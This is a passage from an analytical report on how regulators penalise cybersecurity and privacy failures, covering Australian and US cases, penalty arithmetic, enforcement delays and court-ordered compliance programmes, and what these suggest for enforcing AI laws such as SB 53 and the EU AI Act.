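The maximum was more useful for the company's other two breaches, its poor assessment of the attack and its late report, because the court counted each once. Clinical Labs paid A$800,000 for each, or 36 per cent of the maximum. The penalty for leaving 223,000 people's data exposed was only about five times the penalty for reporting the theft late.

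Justice Halley treated the 223,000 breaches as a single course of conduct. The breaches were extensive, senior managers had been involved, and the company was large and profitable. He wrote that on those facts alone, the total penalty of A$5.8 million would seem "manifestly inadequate". He approved it because Clinical Labs had not acted deliberately, had no earlier breaches, had started improving its security before the attack, had apologised and admitted the breaches, and had given the regulator some 12,000 documents.

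The penalty was about 0.6 per cent of the company's revenue for the year to June 2022, and about 3 per cent of its profit. Justice Halley was satisfied that nobody could regard it as "a cost of doing business". That is hard to check because the judgment, unlike the one in FIIG, has no estimate of what adequate security would have cost.

### Whether FIIG's penalty made compliance pay

A penalty of A$2.5 million may not deter a company that can save A$1.2 million by underspending on security, because the company may never be caught. Suppose it cares only about money and the penalty is the only cost of being caught. If the chance of a penalty is 10 per cent, the expected cost is A$250,000, so the company does better by underspending. Compliance is cheaper only if the chance of a penalty is above 48 per cent (1.2 divided by 2.5).

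FIIG also paid A$500,000 towards ASIC's legal costs and spent about A$1.5 million on remediation after the attack. The judgment does not give FIIG's own legal costs, so the figure in the table, also A$500,000, is an assumption.

| Costs included | Total | Chance of being penalised at which compliance becomes cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | A$2.5 million | 48% |
| Penalty and ASIC's costs | A$3 million | 40% |
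| Penalty and both sides' legal costs | A$3.5 million | 34% |
| All of these and remediation | A$5 million | 24% |

The last row overstates deterrence because it counts remediation costs only for penalised companies, but a company has to clean up after an attack whether or not a regulator sues. A better calculation would separate the chance of an attack from the chance that an attack leads to a penalty.

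Suppose that good security would certainly have stopped the attack, and that one attack in ten leads to a penalty. An attack then costs, on average, A$1.5 million in remediation plus a tenth of A$3.5 million, or A$1.85 million. Good security pays for itself if the chance of an attack over the four years is above 65 per cent. Without a regulator, that threshold would be 80 per cent. The threat of a penalty helps, but most of the incentive comes from the cost of the attack itself.

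If good security would stop only half of attacks, spending the A$1.2 million would reduce the expected cost of an attack by only A$1.1 million, so the company would lose money on it even if an attack were certain. The agreed facts in FIIG do not show which assumption is closer to the truth.

These calculations leave out lost customers and management time, which would strengthen the case for compliance, and delays in payment, which weaken it. FIIG paid almost five years after the midpoint of the period in which it saved the money. Accounting for that delay at an interest rate of 5 per cent raises the 48 per cent in the first row to about 61 per cent.

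A court could try to make up for a low chance of detection with a larger penalty. If only one company in ten is penalised, the penalty would have to exceed A$12 million to outweigh the saving. The statute allowed a penalty that large, but it would have taken nearly all of FIIG's net assets, and courts have to avoid penalties that are oppressively severe. Regulators can probably deter small companies more by catching more breaches than by asking for larger penalties.

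An AI company's own losses from a failure may provide much less of the incentive to prevent it than a company's losses do in cybersecurity. A ransomware attack shuts down the victim's computers, whereas a lending model that refuses good applicants costs the lender only business it never knew it had lost. Deterrence would then have to come mostly from the penalty, but these failures are also the hardest for a regulator to find.

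### Bendigo and the higher Australian maximum

Bendigo and Adelaide Bank agreed to an A$8 million penalty, more than FIIG or Clinical Labs paid, over an attack involving about A$490,000 in unauthorised transactions. The bank recovered all but about A$140,000 of the money and reimbursed everyone affected, according to APRA's *Bendigo and Adelaide Bank admits to breaching its BEAR obligations* (2026). APRA announced the penalty in August 2026, and the Federal Court approved it in November, as Martin reported in *Bendigo Bank hit with $8m penalty over Alliance Bank cyber breach*.

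APRA sued under the Banking Executive Accountability Regime, a part of the Banking Act that a similar law has since replaced. It was the regime's first civil penalty case, according to *APRA v Bendigo and Adelaide Bank* (Beaton, Murray and colleagues, 2026). Besides the year-long gap in its executives' responsibilities, the bank admitted that it had not run its Alliance Bank network with due skill, care and diligence.

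A test in June 2020 found weak password rules at the bank, but when the attack began in March 2023, about 1,600 accounts still had the password "123456". Alliance Bank was a small part of the business, with about 38,000 of the bank's 1.88 million customers in 2020, according to APRA's *Statement of Agreed Facts and Admissions* (2026). The attacker made transactions on only 87 customers' accounts, yet the bank received a larger penalty than Clinical Labs, which exposed the data of 223,000 people. Penalties seem to depend more on the size of the company and the statute it broke than on the number of people affected.

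Beaton and colleagues think the same duty of care could apply to failures of AI governance. They also report that a week after suing, APRA kept in place a December 2025 requirement that the bank hold an extra A$50 million in capital. The bank keeps that money but cannot use it freely. If holding it costs 10 per cent a year, the requirement costs the bank A$5 million a year. APRA can impose such a requirement without going to court.

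Courts sometimes impose larger penalties than companies propose. In May 2026 the Federal Court called Westpac's proposed penalty of A$10 million "little more than derisory" and imposed A$26 million, according to The Lawyer Mag's *Westpac faces $26m penalty for failing to respond to vulnerable customers*. Westpac had admitted most of the conduct but disputed the amount. In a case against ANZ, another bank, a judge raised one penalty from A$40 million to A$50 million, according to FX News Group's *ANZ to pay $250M in penalties for widespread misconduct*.

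Neither of those cases was about cybersecurity, which is still a small part of ASIC's work. ASIC's civil penalties for the last financial year totalled $830 million (Squires, 2026, *ASIC chalks up $830m in civil penalties*), and FIIG's penalty was about 0.3 per cent of that.

Privacy penalties could now be much larger. Hamilton Locke's *$5.8 million penalty for privacy breaches* describes how Parliament raised the maximum for a company in December 2022 to the greatest of A$50 million, three times the benefit it gained, or 30 per cent of its adjusted turnover over the relevant period. The turnover test applies when a court cannot work out the benefit. A limit tied to turnover would be sensible for a single contravention. But if courts keep counting a separate contravention for each person affected, the maximum for a data breach like the one at Clinical Labs would exceed A$11 trillion, several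 times Australia's annual economic output.

The Medibank and Optus attacks happened before the change, but even the old maximum penalty would come to about A$21 trillion in each case, based on MinterEllison's figures for the number of people affected.

### American penalties, from nothing to billions

American outcomes vary far more, partly because the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation. All the companies in this table settled without admitting wrongdoing.

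| Company and agency | People or accounts affected | Payment | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illuminate (FTC, 2026) | 10.1 million students | None to the FTC | Poor security |
| Yahoo (SEC, 2018) | More than 500 million accounts | US$35 million | Waited almost two years to tell investors about a breach |
| Equifax (FTC, the federal consumer finance bureau and states, 2019) | About 147 million people | At least US$575 million | Poor security, including an unpatched flaw |
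| Facebook (FTC, 2019) | Not the basis of the penalty | US$5 billion | Broke an earlier FTC privacy order |

The SEC's penalty against Yahoo came to about 7 cents for each account. Yahoo's shareholders lost ten times as much as the penalty when Yahoo disclosed two huge breaches and Verizon, which was buying its main business, cut the purchase price by US$350 million.

Equifax, a credit reporting company, paid about 17 per cent of a year's revenue. At least US$300 million went to a fund to compensate consumers, US$175 million to states and US$100 million to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau as a civil penalty. The FTC received no civil penalty. Equifax paid so much because other agencies with stronger powers joined the case.

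An AI company could therefore pay nothing or hundreds of millions of dollars for similar conduct, depending on which agencies pursue the case and whether the company is already under an order. That makes penalties hard to predict, but a cautious company may worry more about the small chance of paying as much as Equifax did than about the likely outcome.

### The Meta award and the problem of multiplying

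In October 2026 a state court in New Mexico showed how multiplication can affect the penalty in a contested case. A jury had found that Meta deceived people about privacy and content moderation on Facebook. Much of the case concerned Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that obtained data from about 87 million profiles.

In New Mexico's case against Meta, the jury counted 43,899,725 violations. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026), an Associated Press report, attributes the large number to the state's argument that Facebook's public statements had deceived everyone in New Mexico, including people who did not use the platform. So on some counts, the jury found 2.1 million violations, roughly one for each resident.

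The law allows up to US$5,000 per violation, or US$219.5 billion for all the violations in the state's case against Meta. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that Judge Francis Mathew held that the conduct justified the maximum for each violation, then cut the total to US$25 billion, about US$570 per violation. The state had asked for US$35 billion to US$40 billion, and Meta had argued for no more than US$3.45 billion.

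The award comes to almost US$12,000 per resident, against A$19 per person in Clinical Labs. Differences between the cases justify some of the gap. The judge found that Facebook had continued to make promises after its own employees warned that it could not keep them, whereas Clinical Labs had been careless, admitted it and cooperated. But much of the gap comes from choices about what to count and how far to reduce the result.

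Meta is expected to appeal, and it has reasonable arguments. It says the state never showed that any New Mexican saw the statements, relied on them or was harmed by them, and that such a large fine would be unconstitutional. A higher court could also reduce the number of violations. The fine grows by 15 per cent a year in the meantime.

Meta's other settlements suggest that it would have paid much less without going to trial. Hendricks reports that it paid US$459 million to resolve cases from 46 states and two territories, although ABC News gives US$18 billion for a settlement with 48 states. Insurance Business' *US state court slams Meta with a fine bigger than the GDP* (2026) points out that Australia's privacy regulator sued Facebook in 2020 using the same method of counting and obtained "a small fraction" of New Mexico's award. The Australian case involved about 311,000 people and ended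 in 2024 with a A$50 million compensation programme and no admission.

In an earlier New Mexico trial over child safety, the jury dealt with the same problem differently. According to New Mexico Courts' *State ex rel. Torrez v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), the court told jurors to count the people under 18 who had used Meta's platforms because the company had not properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if it had. The state wanted more than US$2 billion, based on 207,800 teenage users a month, as KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026) reports.

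The jury settled on 75,000 violations at the full US$5,000 each, or US$375 million. Jurors said the number was a compromise, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). They kept the total down by choosing a lower count, while Judge Mathew accepted the jury's count and reduced the penalty per violation.

Penalties counted per user can be large for any popular AI product. Suppose a company falsely claims that doctors check its chatbot's medical answers, and 300,000 New Mexicans use the chatbot. At one violation per user, the maximum penalty would be US$1.5 billion. If the appeal courts uphold the Meta award, an old consumer law of this kind could expose an AI developer to far larger penalties than any of the new American AI statutes.

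### Maximum fines for frontier developers

California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to US$1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act will allow up to US$1 million for a first violation and US$3 million for later ones. The EU's AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The table compares these limits with California's revenue threshold for a "large" developer and with OpenAI's 2025 revenue of about US$13 billion. OpenAI's revenue has grown since then.

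| Law | Developer with revenue of US$500 million | OpenAI, on its 2025 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | 0.2% of revenue | Less than 0.01% |
| RAISE Act, one later violation | 0.6% | About 0.02% |
| EU AI Act | Slightly more than 3% | 3%, or about US$390 million |

On those figures, OpenAI earned US$1 million about every 40 minutes. Suppose a developer of that size had promised to run a test that would delay a new model by a week, and the model would raise its revenue by 1 per cent. Skipping the test would bring in an extra US$2.5 million, so the developer would gain even if it were certain to pay the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53.

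California could seek a larger penalty by counting more violations. If the developer skipped 50 promised tests, the Attorney General could argue for US$50 million. It is less clear whether one false statement read by a million people would count as one violation or a million. If a court chose a million, the maximum penalty would be US$1 trillion, and the court would face the same difficulty as Justice Halley.

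The EU's approach avoids this problem because the maximum fine rises with a company's revenue. Meta had revenue of about US$201 billion in 2025, so a fine of 3 per cent would be about US$6 billion. That is a tenth of its annual profit, which Michigan Public's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026) puts at about US$60 billion. But the EU has not yet fined a model developer under the AI Act, and both Australian judgments show that the maximum fine is a poor predictor of the usual one.

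A finding that a large developer lied about safety could also drive away business customers or lead legislators to pass a stricter law. For the largest developers, these risks probably matter more than a US$1 million fine.

### What studies have found

Direct evidence on whether penalties improve cybersecurity is scarce. Few companies publish their security budgets, and regulators have penalised too few companies for a good statistical comparison. Researchers have learned more about laws that require companies to disclose breaches.

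*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti, 2011) compared changes in reported identity theft from 2002 to 2009 across American states, which had passed disclosure laws at different times. It estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1 per cent on average. Companies may not be responsible for all of this modest reduction, since people who learn of a breach can also protect themselves by cancelling a card or watching their accounts.

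A law can also encourage a particular measure without reducing harm. Many state laws exempt encrypted data from disclosure, which gives organisations a reason to encrypt. Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker's *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* (2011) found no fall in publicised data losses at American hospitals that used encryption, and losses from internal fraud and missing equipment increased. Hospitals may have relied on the software and become less careful elsewhere, although those that chose encryption may also have differed in ways the study could not measure. An AI law that rewarded one kind of test could have a similar effect.

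Companies may not spend more on security because a typical incident costs them little. In *Examining the Costs and Causes of Cyber Incidents* (2016), Romanosky analysed a database of about 12,000 incidents and found that a typical one cost the company less than US$200,000, or about 0.4 per cent of its annual revenue. A few cost far more. The figure leaves out most of the harm to customers, which penalties are supposed to make companies take into account.

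Better evidence on fines comes from pollution regulation. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward, in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), studied American pulp and paper mills and found that one additional fine reduced violations statewide by about two thirds in the following year. Almost all of the reduction came from mills that saw the regulator fine another mill. Sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect, which is discouraging for an agency such as the FTC, whose first sanction is usually an order without a fine.

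Publicity can also deter violations. In 2009 the American workplace safety agency began issuing press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a set amount. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Matthew Johnson compared the effects of cases just above and just below that amount. He found that other nearby workplaces broke fewer rules after a press release, and that the agency would have needed 210 inspections to achieve the same improvement.

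AI regulators may not get results as good as those at the paper mills. The mills had to measure their discharges and report them regularly, so a manager who read about a competitor's fine knew that the regulator would see the next violation too. A bank with a biased lending model has no comparable figure to report, and its managers may not know that the model is biased.

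## How often and how quickly regulators act

A penalty deters less if it comes years after the breach, and even less if most companies never face one. In the main cybersecurity cases, about four years passed between the attack and the outcome. Australia's privacy regulator has gone to court over only about one in 900 of the data breaches that organisations reported to it between 2021 and 2023.

### Four years from attack to outcome

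The table measures most cases from the start of the attack. It measures RI Advice and SolarWinds from when each company learned of the intrusion, and LabMD from when Tiversa downloaded the patient file. The figures are rounded, so they don't always add up exactly.

| Case | Incident | Filing | Outcome | Months to filing | Months from filing to outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LabMD (FTC) | February 2008 | August 2013 | Contested; LabMD won on appeal, June 2018 | 66 | 57 | 123 |
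| Wyndham (FTC) | April 2008 | June 2012 | Contested, then settled without admission, December 2015 | 50 | 42 | 92 |
| RI Advice (ASIC) | May 2018 | August 2020 | Admitted, May 2022 | 27 | 20 | 48 |
| SolarWinds (SEC) | December 2020 | October 2023 | Contested; SEC dropped the case, November 2025 | 35 | 25 | 59 |
| Illuminate (FTC) | December 2021 | December 2025 | Settled without admission, June 2026 | 47 | 6 | 53 |
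| Clinical Labs (OAIC) | February 2022 | November 2023 | Admitted, October 2025 | 20 | 23 | 43 |
| Bendigo (APRA) | March 2023 | August 2026 | Admitted, November 2026 | 41 | 3 | 45 |
| FIIG (ASIC) | May 2023 | March 2025 | Admitted, February 2026 | 22 | 11 | 33 |

The median time from incident to penalty is about 50 months. Including Fortnum would barely change it, since that theft happened between mid-2022 and mid-2023 and the penalty came in October 2026. The three companies that fought in court had the longest cases, at 59 months or more, while the others took at most 53.

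Most of the time in a case passes before the regulator files. The median is 38 months before filing and about 22 months after it, and only the Clinical Labs case took longer after filing than before. The filing date can mislead because some regulators negotiate the settlement first. According to *Bank lät 1 598 konton ha lösenordet ”123456* (Colliander, 2026), Bendigo's court case ended on 24 November 2026, just over three months after APRA brought it, but the bank had already agreed to the penalty.

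In the Clinical Labs case, the company took four and a half months to report the attack. The OAIC opened an investigation about five months later, in December 2022, and sued eleven months after that. A stricter reporting deadline could have cut about four months from the total of 43.

A regulator can be slow even when no court is involved. Optus published customers' details in the White Pages telephone directory although they had asked it not to. The breach lasted from October 2015 to September 2019 and affected 41,728 customers who had moved their numbers to Optus (So, 2026, *Optus found to have violated individuals’ privacy in White Pages listing*). The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner announced its investigation on 6 August 2021 and published its determination on 11 June 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Privacy Commissioner published determination against Optus over failure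 to protect personal information*). The investigation alone took 58 months, and the Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, has yet to decide on compensation.

In the White Pages case, which involved no hacker, Optus knew that its systems were not carrying out some customers' requests and didn't do enough to fix the systems. Kind did not accept the difficulty of upgrading old systems as a reason to delay. An AI product that kept using people's data after they had opted out would raise much the same issue.

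### Medibank and Optus are still waiting

A median of finished cases leaves out the slowest ones, which are still open. The OAIC sued Medibank in June 2024 over its October 2022 breach, and Digital Policy Alert dates the OAIC's case against Optus to 8 August 2025, almost three years after Optus disclosed its breach. By December 2026, both matters had lasted about as long as the median finished case.

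The Optus trial is due to start in June 2027. Allens' *2025 regulatory enforcement trends and what they mean for the year ahead* says the court will hear the OAIC's case together with a customer class action and a case by the communications regulator. The class action against Medibank goes to trial in October 2027, and the judge expects it to take at least four weeks (Maguire 2026, *Medibank data-breach trial in Australia set for October 2027*). If neither OAIC case ends before then, adding them to the table raises the median to about 55 months.

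Nicholson (2026) reports in *Data Privacy And Information Security* that Medibank and the OAIC had until 30 September 2026 to complete mediation. They do not appear to have announced a settlement. Nicholson adds that the OAIC's summary of its allegations against Optus is not public and probably won't be for some time. Other companies therefore cannot learn even what the regulator thinks Optus did wrong, more than four years after the breach.

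### How long a new power goes unused

Courts have been able to impose civil penalties under the Privacy Act since March 2014, but none did so until the Clinical Labs case. Other powers have also taken years to produce a first result.

| Power | In force from | First result | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Act civil penalties | March 2014 | Clinical Labs, October 2025 | 11 years 7 months |
| Penalties under the bank accountability regime | July 2018 for the largest banks, July 2019 for others | Bendigo, November 2026 | 8 years 4 months |
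| Civil penalties for breaching general licence duties, as used in cybersecurity | March 2019 | FIIG, February 2026 | 6 years 11 months |
| EU fines on very large platforms under the Digital Services Act | August 2023 | X, December 2025 | 2 years 3 months |
| The OAIC's wider power to issue infringement notices | December 2024 | First notices, December 2026 | 2 years |

Part of the delay is unavoidable. A new penalty normally applies only to later conduct, so the regulator has to wait for a suitable breach and then spend several years on the case. The OAIC also had less information about breaches before 2018, when the law first required organisations to report serious data breaches. By 2024, many businesses believed the regulator rarely used its penalty power, according to Mondaq's *A turning point in privacy enforcement*.

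The OAIC first tried to use it against Facebook, now Meta, over the Cambridge Analytica affair. The OAIC's *Privacy Folder*, a set of briefing notes from November 2025, says that the alleged breaches ran from March 2014 to May 2015 and that the regulator sued on 9 March 2020. Meta's American parent company then spent three years disputing the Australian courts' jurisdiction over it.

The case ended in December 2024 with a A$50 million payment scheme, but no admission and no penalty. Australians could claim for a specific loss or for "generalised concern or embarrassment". The scheme's administrator has until 17 December 2026, more than eleven years after the events, to work out how much to pay them. Most large AI developers are also foreign and could try the same jurisdictional argument, although Parliament has since made it harder to win.

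Regulators seem to use their smaller powers sooner. Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, can issue an infringement notice without going to court, but the penalty is limited to A$66,000 for a listed company, according to Clifford Chance's *Spotlight on data protection regulatory risks in Australia* (2026). The same reforms created a middle tier of penalties, up to A$3.3 million for a company, for breaches of privacy that are not serious, but the OAIC still has to go to court for those.

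The first penalty under California's SB 53 would come in early 2028 if enforcement follows the quickest of these examples, and in 2037 if it follows the Privacy Act. I expect it nearer the early date, because a missing framework or a late report is easy to prove and the Attorney General has far more lawyers than the OAIC had in 2014. But the law covers few companies and narrow events, so he may have to wait a long time for a good case.

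### One breach in 900

The OAIC's three court cases over data breaches (Clinical Labs, Medibank and Optus) all concern attacks in 2022. It took 20 to 35 months to file them, so it has probably already filed most of the cases it will ever bring over breaches from 2021 to 2023. *Notifiable Data Breaches (OAIC)* (2026), an unofficial table of the regulator's figures, gives about 2,700 notifications for those three years, so the three cases amount to about 0.1 per cent of notifications.

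A broader count includes the OAIC's undertaking from the charity Oxfam, its determination against the wine seller Vinomofo, and the cases that ASIC and APRA brought against FIIG, Fortnum and Bendigo. This brings the total to eight, or about one in 340. Allens reported early in 2026 that the OAIC was still investigating the lender Latitude and the law firm HWL Ebsworth, both of which suffered breaches in 2023, so the number may rise a little.

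The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) took 32 days on average to close a data breach notification, according to its *Annual report 2024–25*. OAIC's *Data breach notifications increase to all time high in 2025* reports that the number of notifications has kept growing, reaching 1,205 in 2025.

Many organisations that suffer a breach had reasonable security, so a low rate of action does not mean that the regulator let hundreds of guilty companies go. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) spent almost eleven months on preliminary inquiries into the airline Qantas after attackers took data on millions of its customers in 2025. *Privacy Commissioner completes preliminary inquiries into Qantas 2025 data incident* says the inquiries found no failings in the steps Qantas took to protect the data, so Privacy Commissioner Carly Kind did not open a full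 investigation.

People who complain individually can also wait a long time. Kind wrote in February 2026 that the OAIC was unlikely to make much progress on a new complaint for six to twelve months, according to iTnews' *Privacy watchdog to refocus on "systemic harms and market practices"*. One person complained in November 2022 that a former partner who worked at American Express had looked at their personal information. Three years later the OAIC had still not made a final decision, and the Ombudsman was investigating the delay. Someone wrongly refused a loan because of a lending model would have a similarly small claim, and probably less evidence.

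### What the selection does to a forecast

The OAIC takes the largest cases to court. The average cyber incident reported in the first half of 2025 affected just over 10,000 people, according to Kind in *Latest Notifiable Data Breach statistics for January to June 2025*. The Clinical Labs breach affected about 22 times as many people, and the Optus breach about 950 times as many. A forecast based on these cases would exaggerate what an ordinary company should expect to pay.

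If one in 900 notified breaches led to a penalty of A$5.8 million, the amount imposed in Clinical Labs, the expected penalty would be only about A$6,400 per breach. But that average would be useless to a health insurer with millions of customers, because its chance of being sued is much higher than one in 900.

Because regulators choose which companies to sue, they also look more successful than they would be against a typical company. Suppose 1,000 companies report AI failures, 100 of them have broken the law, and the regulator sues the worst three and wins every time. Those wins would be almost no guide to how a court would treat the other 97, let alone the 900 that did nothing wrong. This may partly explain why the Australian cybersecurity judgments look so one-sided. FIIG and Clinical Labs had so many gaps in their security that going to trial would have been too risky for them.

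The rate at which regulators act will be harder to calculate for AI, because nobody has a complete count of AI failures. From 2027, California must publish an anonymised yearly summary of the critical safety incidents reported to it. That will give a count of the rarest and most serious failures, but not of wrongly refused loans or bad medical advice.

### When the regulator's leadership changes

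The number of cases can also fall sharply without any change in the law. Between June 2024 and mid-January 2025, the SEC settled with seven companies over how they had handled or disclosed hacks, including Unisys and R.R. Donnelley. Since its leadership changed on 20 January 2025, the agency has dropped the SolarWinds case and does not appear to have brought another case of this kind. At the earlier rate, it would have brought more than 20 by now.

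New leaders can also undo finished cases. In December 2024 the FTC finalized an order against Rytr, whose AI writing service could produce detailed customer reviews from very little input. The FTC had alleged that this gave people the means to post fake reviews, and the order banned Rytr from offering any service that generates reviews. FTC orders of this kind normally last 20 years, but the agency set this one aside after a year, on 22 December 2025. It said that its complaint had not met the requirements of Section 5 and that the order burdened AI innovation. Andrew Ferguson, who had dissented from the order, had become chair by then.

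The FTC still brings cases, such as its action against Illuminate and those over false claims about AI. A company that treats the Rytr reversal as permission to be careless is taking a risk, because federal agencies generally have five years to seek a civil penalty. A Commission with different priorities in 2029 could still pursue conduct from 2025.

State attorneys general can act in the meantime. In July 2025, Massachusetts reached a US$2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest, which admitted no wrongdoing. The state alleged, among other things, that Earnest had not tested its lending models for discriminatory results. The case is close to the hypothetical one of the lender that refused the wrong people, and it shows that states can bring such cases under existing law. But a state normally protects only its own residents, so borrowers elsewhere may get nothing.

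Leadership changes have had less effect on Australia's privacy cases. The OAIC sued Clinical Labs and Medibank under Information Commissioner Angelene Falk and has continued both cases under her successor, Elizabeth Tydd.

### AI cases so far

Only a few AI cases have gone far enough to compare. They begin at different points, so the durations are a rough guide.

| Case | Starting point | Outcome | Months |
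|---|---|---|---|
| Evolv (FTC) | Stabbing at a school with its scanners, October 2022 | Settled, November 2024 | 25 |
| Replika, a companion chatbot (Italy) | Emergency order, February 2023 | €5 million fine, April 2025 | 26 |
| OpenAI (Italy) | ChatGPT data leak, March 2023 | €15 million fine, December 2024; a court annulled it, March 2026 | 21 to the fine, 36 to the annulment |
| Rite Aid (FTC) | Stopped using facial recognition, July 2020 | Settled while disputing the allegations, December 2023 | 41 |
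| Bunnings, a hardware chain (OAIC) | End of the facial recognition use that the OAIC examined, November 2021 | Breach finding, October 2024; a tribunal overturned much of it, February 2026 | 35 to the finding, 51 to the tribunal's decision |

These cases look slightly quicker than the cybersecurity ones, but that may only be because the FTC had already agreed its settlements when it announced them and the Italian regulator does not need a court to impose a fine. When a company challenged the result, the case took more than a year longer.

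OpenAI and Bunnings both challenged the regulator and won at least most of what they wanted. Allens reports that the tribunal let Bunnings scan faces without consent to combat retail crime and protect people from violence, but agreed with the regulator that the company should have told customers and assessed the privacy risks first. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they are a reason to be careful with predictions based on companies that settled, since regulators may lose more often once AI companies start contesting cases.

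### When the model is gone before the case ends

Suppose a developer releases a chatbot in January 2027 and replaces the underlying model every six months. If a regulator's case over a failure in the first model takes 50 months, it will end in March 2031, after eight replacements. An order to fix the original model would be useless by then.

Old cybersecurity cases had a milder form of this problem. Clinical Labs planned to stop using Medlab's systems within months of the attack, and Bendigo had fixed its weaknesses before APRA sued. The judgments were still useful because they dealt with how the companies managed risk, which usually changes more slowly than their equipment. A developer that skipped safety tests on one model may well skip them on the next, so a finding about its testing process could still matter in 2031. A finding that the old model gave wrong answers about medicines would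 by then matter mainly to the people those answers had harmed.

Evidence may disappear even sooner. The EU's rules for high-risk systems will require companies to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months, while the median cybersecurity case took 38 months to reach a court or formal complaint. Soon after the failure, a regulator would have to order the company to preserve its records and a working copy of the model. Without the copy, an expert could not rerun the questions that led to the harm.

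### Whether AI laws or emergency powers are faster

Reporting deadlines in the new AI laws should help at the beginning, when a regulator would otherwise know nothing, but they do not speed up the investigation or the court case. Under SB 53, the Attorney General still has to sue for a penalty, and the law gives no one the power to take a dangerous model off the market.

The EU's AI Office has stronger powers. It can order the developer of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also ask the European Commission to fine the developer, without going to court first. The Commission's case against the social network X under the Digital Services Act may be the best guide to how quickly the office will act. The Commission opened formal proceedings in December 2023 and fined X €120 million two years later, a fine X then challenged in court. At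 that pace, a case opened against an AI developer in January 2027 would lead to a fine in early 2029, before any appeal.

Regulators can act far faster when they use emergency powers. On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked the service there. The authority then listed the changes it wanted. OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy on 28 April, after giving people more information about how it used their data, adding a way to object to the use of that data in training, and asking users to confirm their age.

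The emergency order produced changes within about a month, while the fine took 21 months and was overturned in court. The order worked partly because OpenAI could meet most of the conditions without retraining its model. If the authority had demanded that ChatGPT stop making false statements about people, OpenAI could not have complied in a month, or perhaps at all.

Blocking a product also affects people who were using it harmlessly. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023) studied more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries and estimated that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban. Output then recovered, and the use of tools to get around the block increased. A regulator with incomplete evidence has to weigh this disruption against the harm that could occur while it investigates. An order limited to the dangerous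 function, such as a chatbot's advice about medicines, would cause less disruption if the developer can switch that function off separately.

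## Compliance programmes, bans and personal liability

Courts and regulators have remedies that can affect a company for years, whereas a fine ends once the company pays it and an emergency order may last only weeks. They can have an outside expert monitor the company, forbid it to use a technology, or take action against the people who ran it.

### FIIG's programme, step by step

On 9 February 2026, the Federal Court of Australia approved FIIG's A$2.5 million penalty and ordered a compliance programme that FIIG had agreed to.

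1. Within 90 days, FIIG engages an independent expert. ASIC has to approve both the expert and the terms of the engagement.
2. Within 45 business days, the expert reports on what else FIIG needs to manage its cybersecurity risk reasonably. ASIC gets a copy within another 7 business days.
3. Within 15 business days of that, FIIG agrees a timetable for the work after consulting ASIC and the expert. The end date has to be the earliest that is practicable, unless ASIC agrees to another.
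4. FIIG starts the work within 45 days and finishes by the end date.
5. Between 90 and 180 days after the end date, the expert reports on whether FIIG did the work fully and properly.
6. Within 10 days, the chief executive signs a statement for ASIC. It says that he or she has read and understood both reports, has made reasonable enquiries, and believes that FIIG has done the work.

FIIG pays for the whole compliance programme. If each step took as long as the order allows, FIIG would have its timetable after about six months. If the work then took another six months, ASIC would receive the signed statement about a year and a half after the judgment.

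The order requires FIIG to manage risk "reasonably", a word that was one reason the FTC's order against LabMD failed. But here the expert turns the word into a list of tasks with a deadline, so a judge could easily check whether FIIG had finished them. Justice Derrington wrote that such a programme should be specific enough to avoid uncertainty without becoming unworkable, and he thought this one met that standard.

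The same design would suit the lender whose model refused the wrong people. An expert might tell it to restart the monthly file checks and to compare approvals before and after every update. The design is weak at the end, because FIIG's expert reviews the finished work only once, three to six months later, and the order requires no more checks after the chief executive signs. A developer that updates its model every month would have replaced it several times by then, so an AI programme would need at least one more inspection after a major update.

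ASIC may report publicly on FIIG's progress, but it will not publish the expert's reports. Secrecy makes sense for a list of vulnerabilities in a company's network. It would do more harm in AI, where other companies badly need to know what a competent expert considers adequate. A court could order a public version that leaves out details that would help an attacker.

### The FTC's assessors

FTC orders last much longer. Even the new, shorter ones against Illuminate and Illusory run for ten years. Both require regular assessments by an outside firm and a yearly certificate of compliance, according to Inside Privacy. Illuminate's head of security signs its certificate, while at Illusory the chief executive does. Having the chief executive sign seems better to me, since a head of security can rarely approve the budget for whatever is missing.

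The assessments have a poor reputation. In *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018), the lawyer Megan Gray found that they were much weaker than the word "audit" suggests. Assessors could base their conclusions largely on what the company's managers told them. Facebook's assessor, PwC, concluded that the company's privacy controls had worked effectively from February 2015 to February 2017, a period in which Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica held its users' data.

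The FTC changed its standard order in 2019. Assessors must now identify the evidence for each conclusion and may not rely solely on management's word, and the FTC can reject a company's choice of assessor. These changes address the most serious parts of Gray's criticism, but the company still chooses and pays the assessor.

An assessor also looks only at what the order covers. Rite Aid had been under an FTC data security order for about two years when it began using facial recognition, and that order did not cover whether a camera system flagged the right people. An order written for an AI company's chatbot might similarly not cover an agent the company releases three years later.

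### Banning a technology

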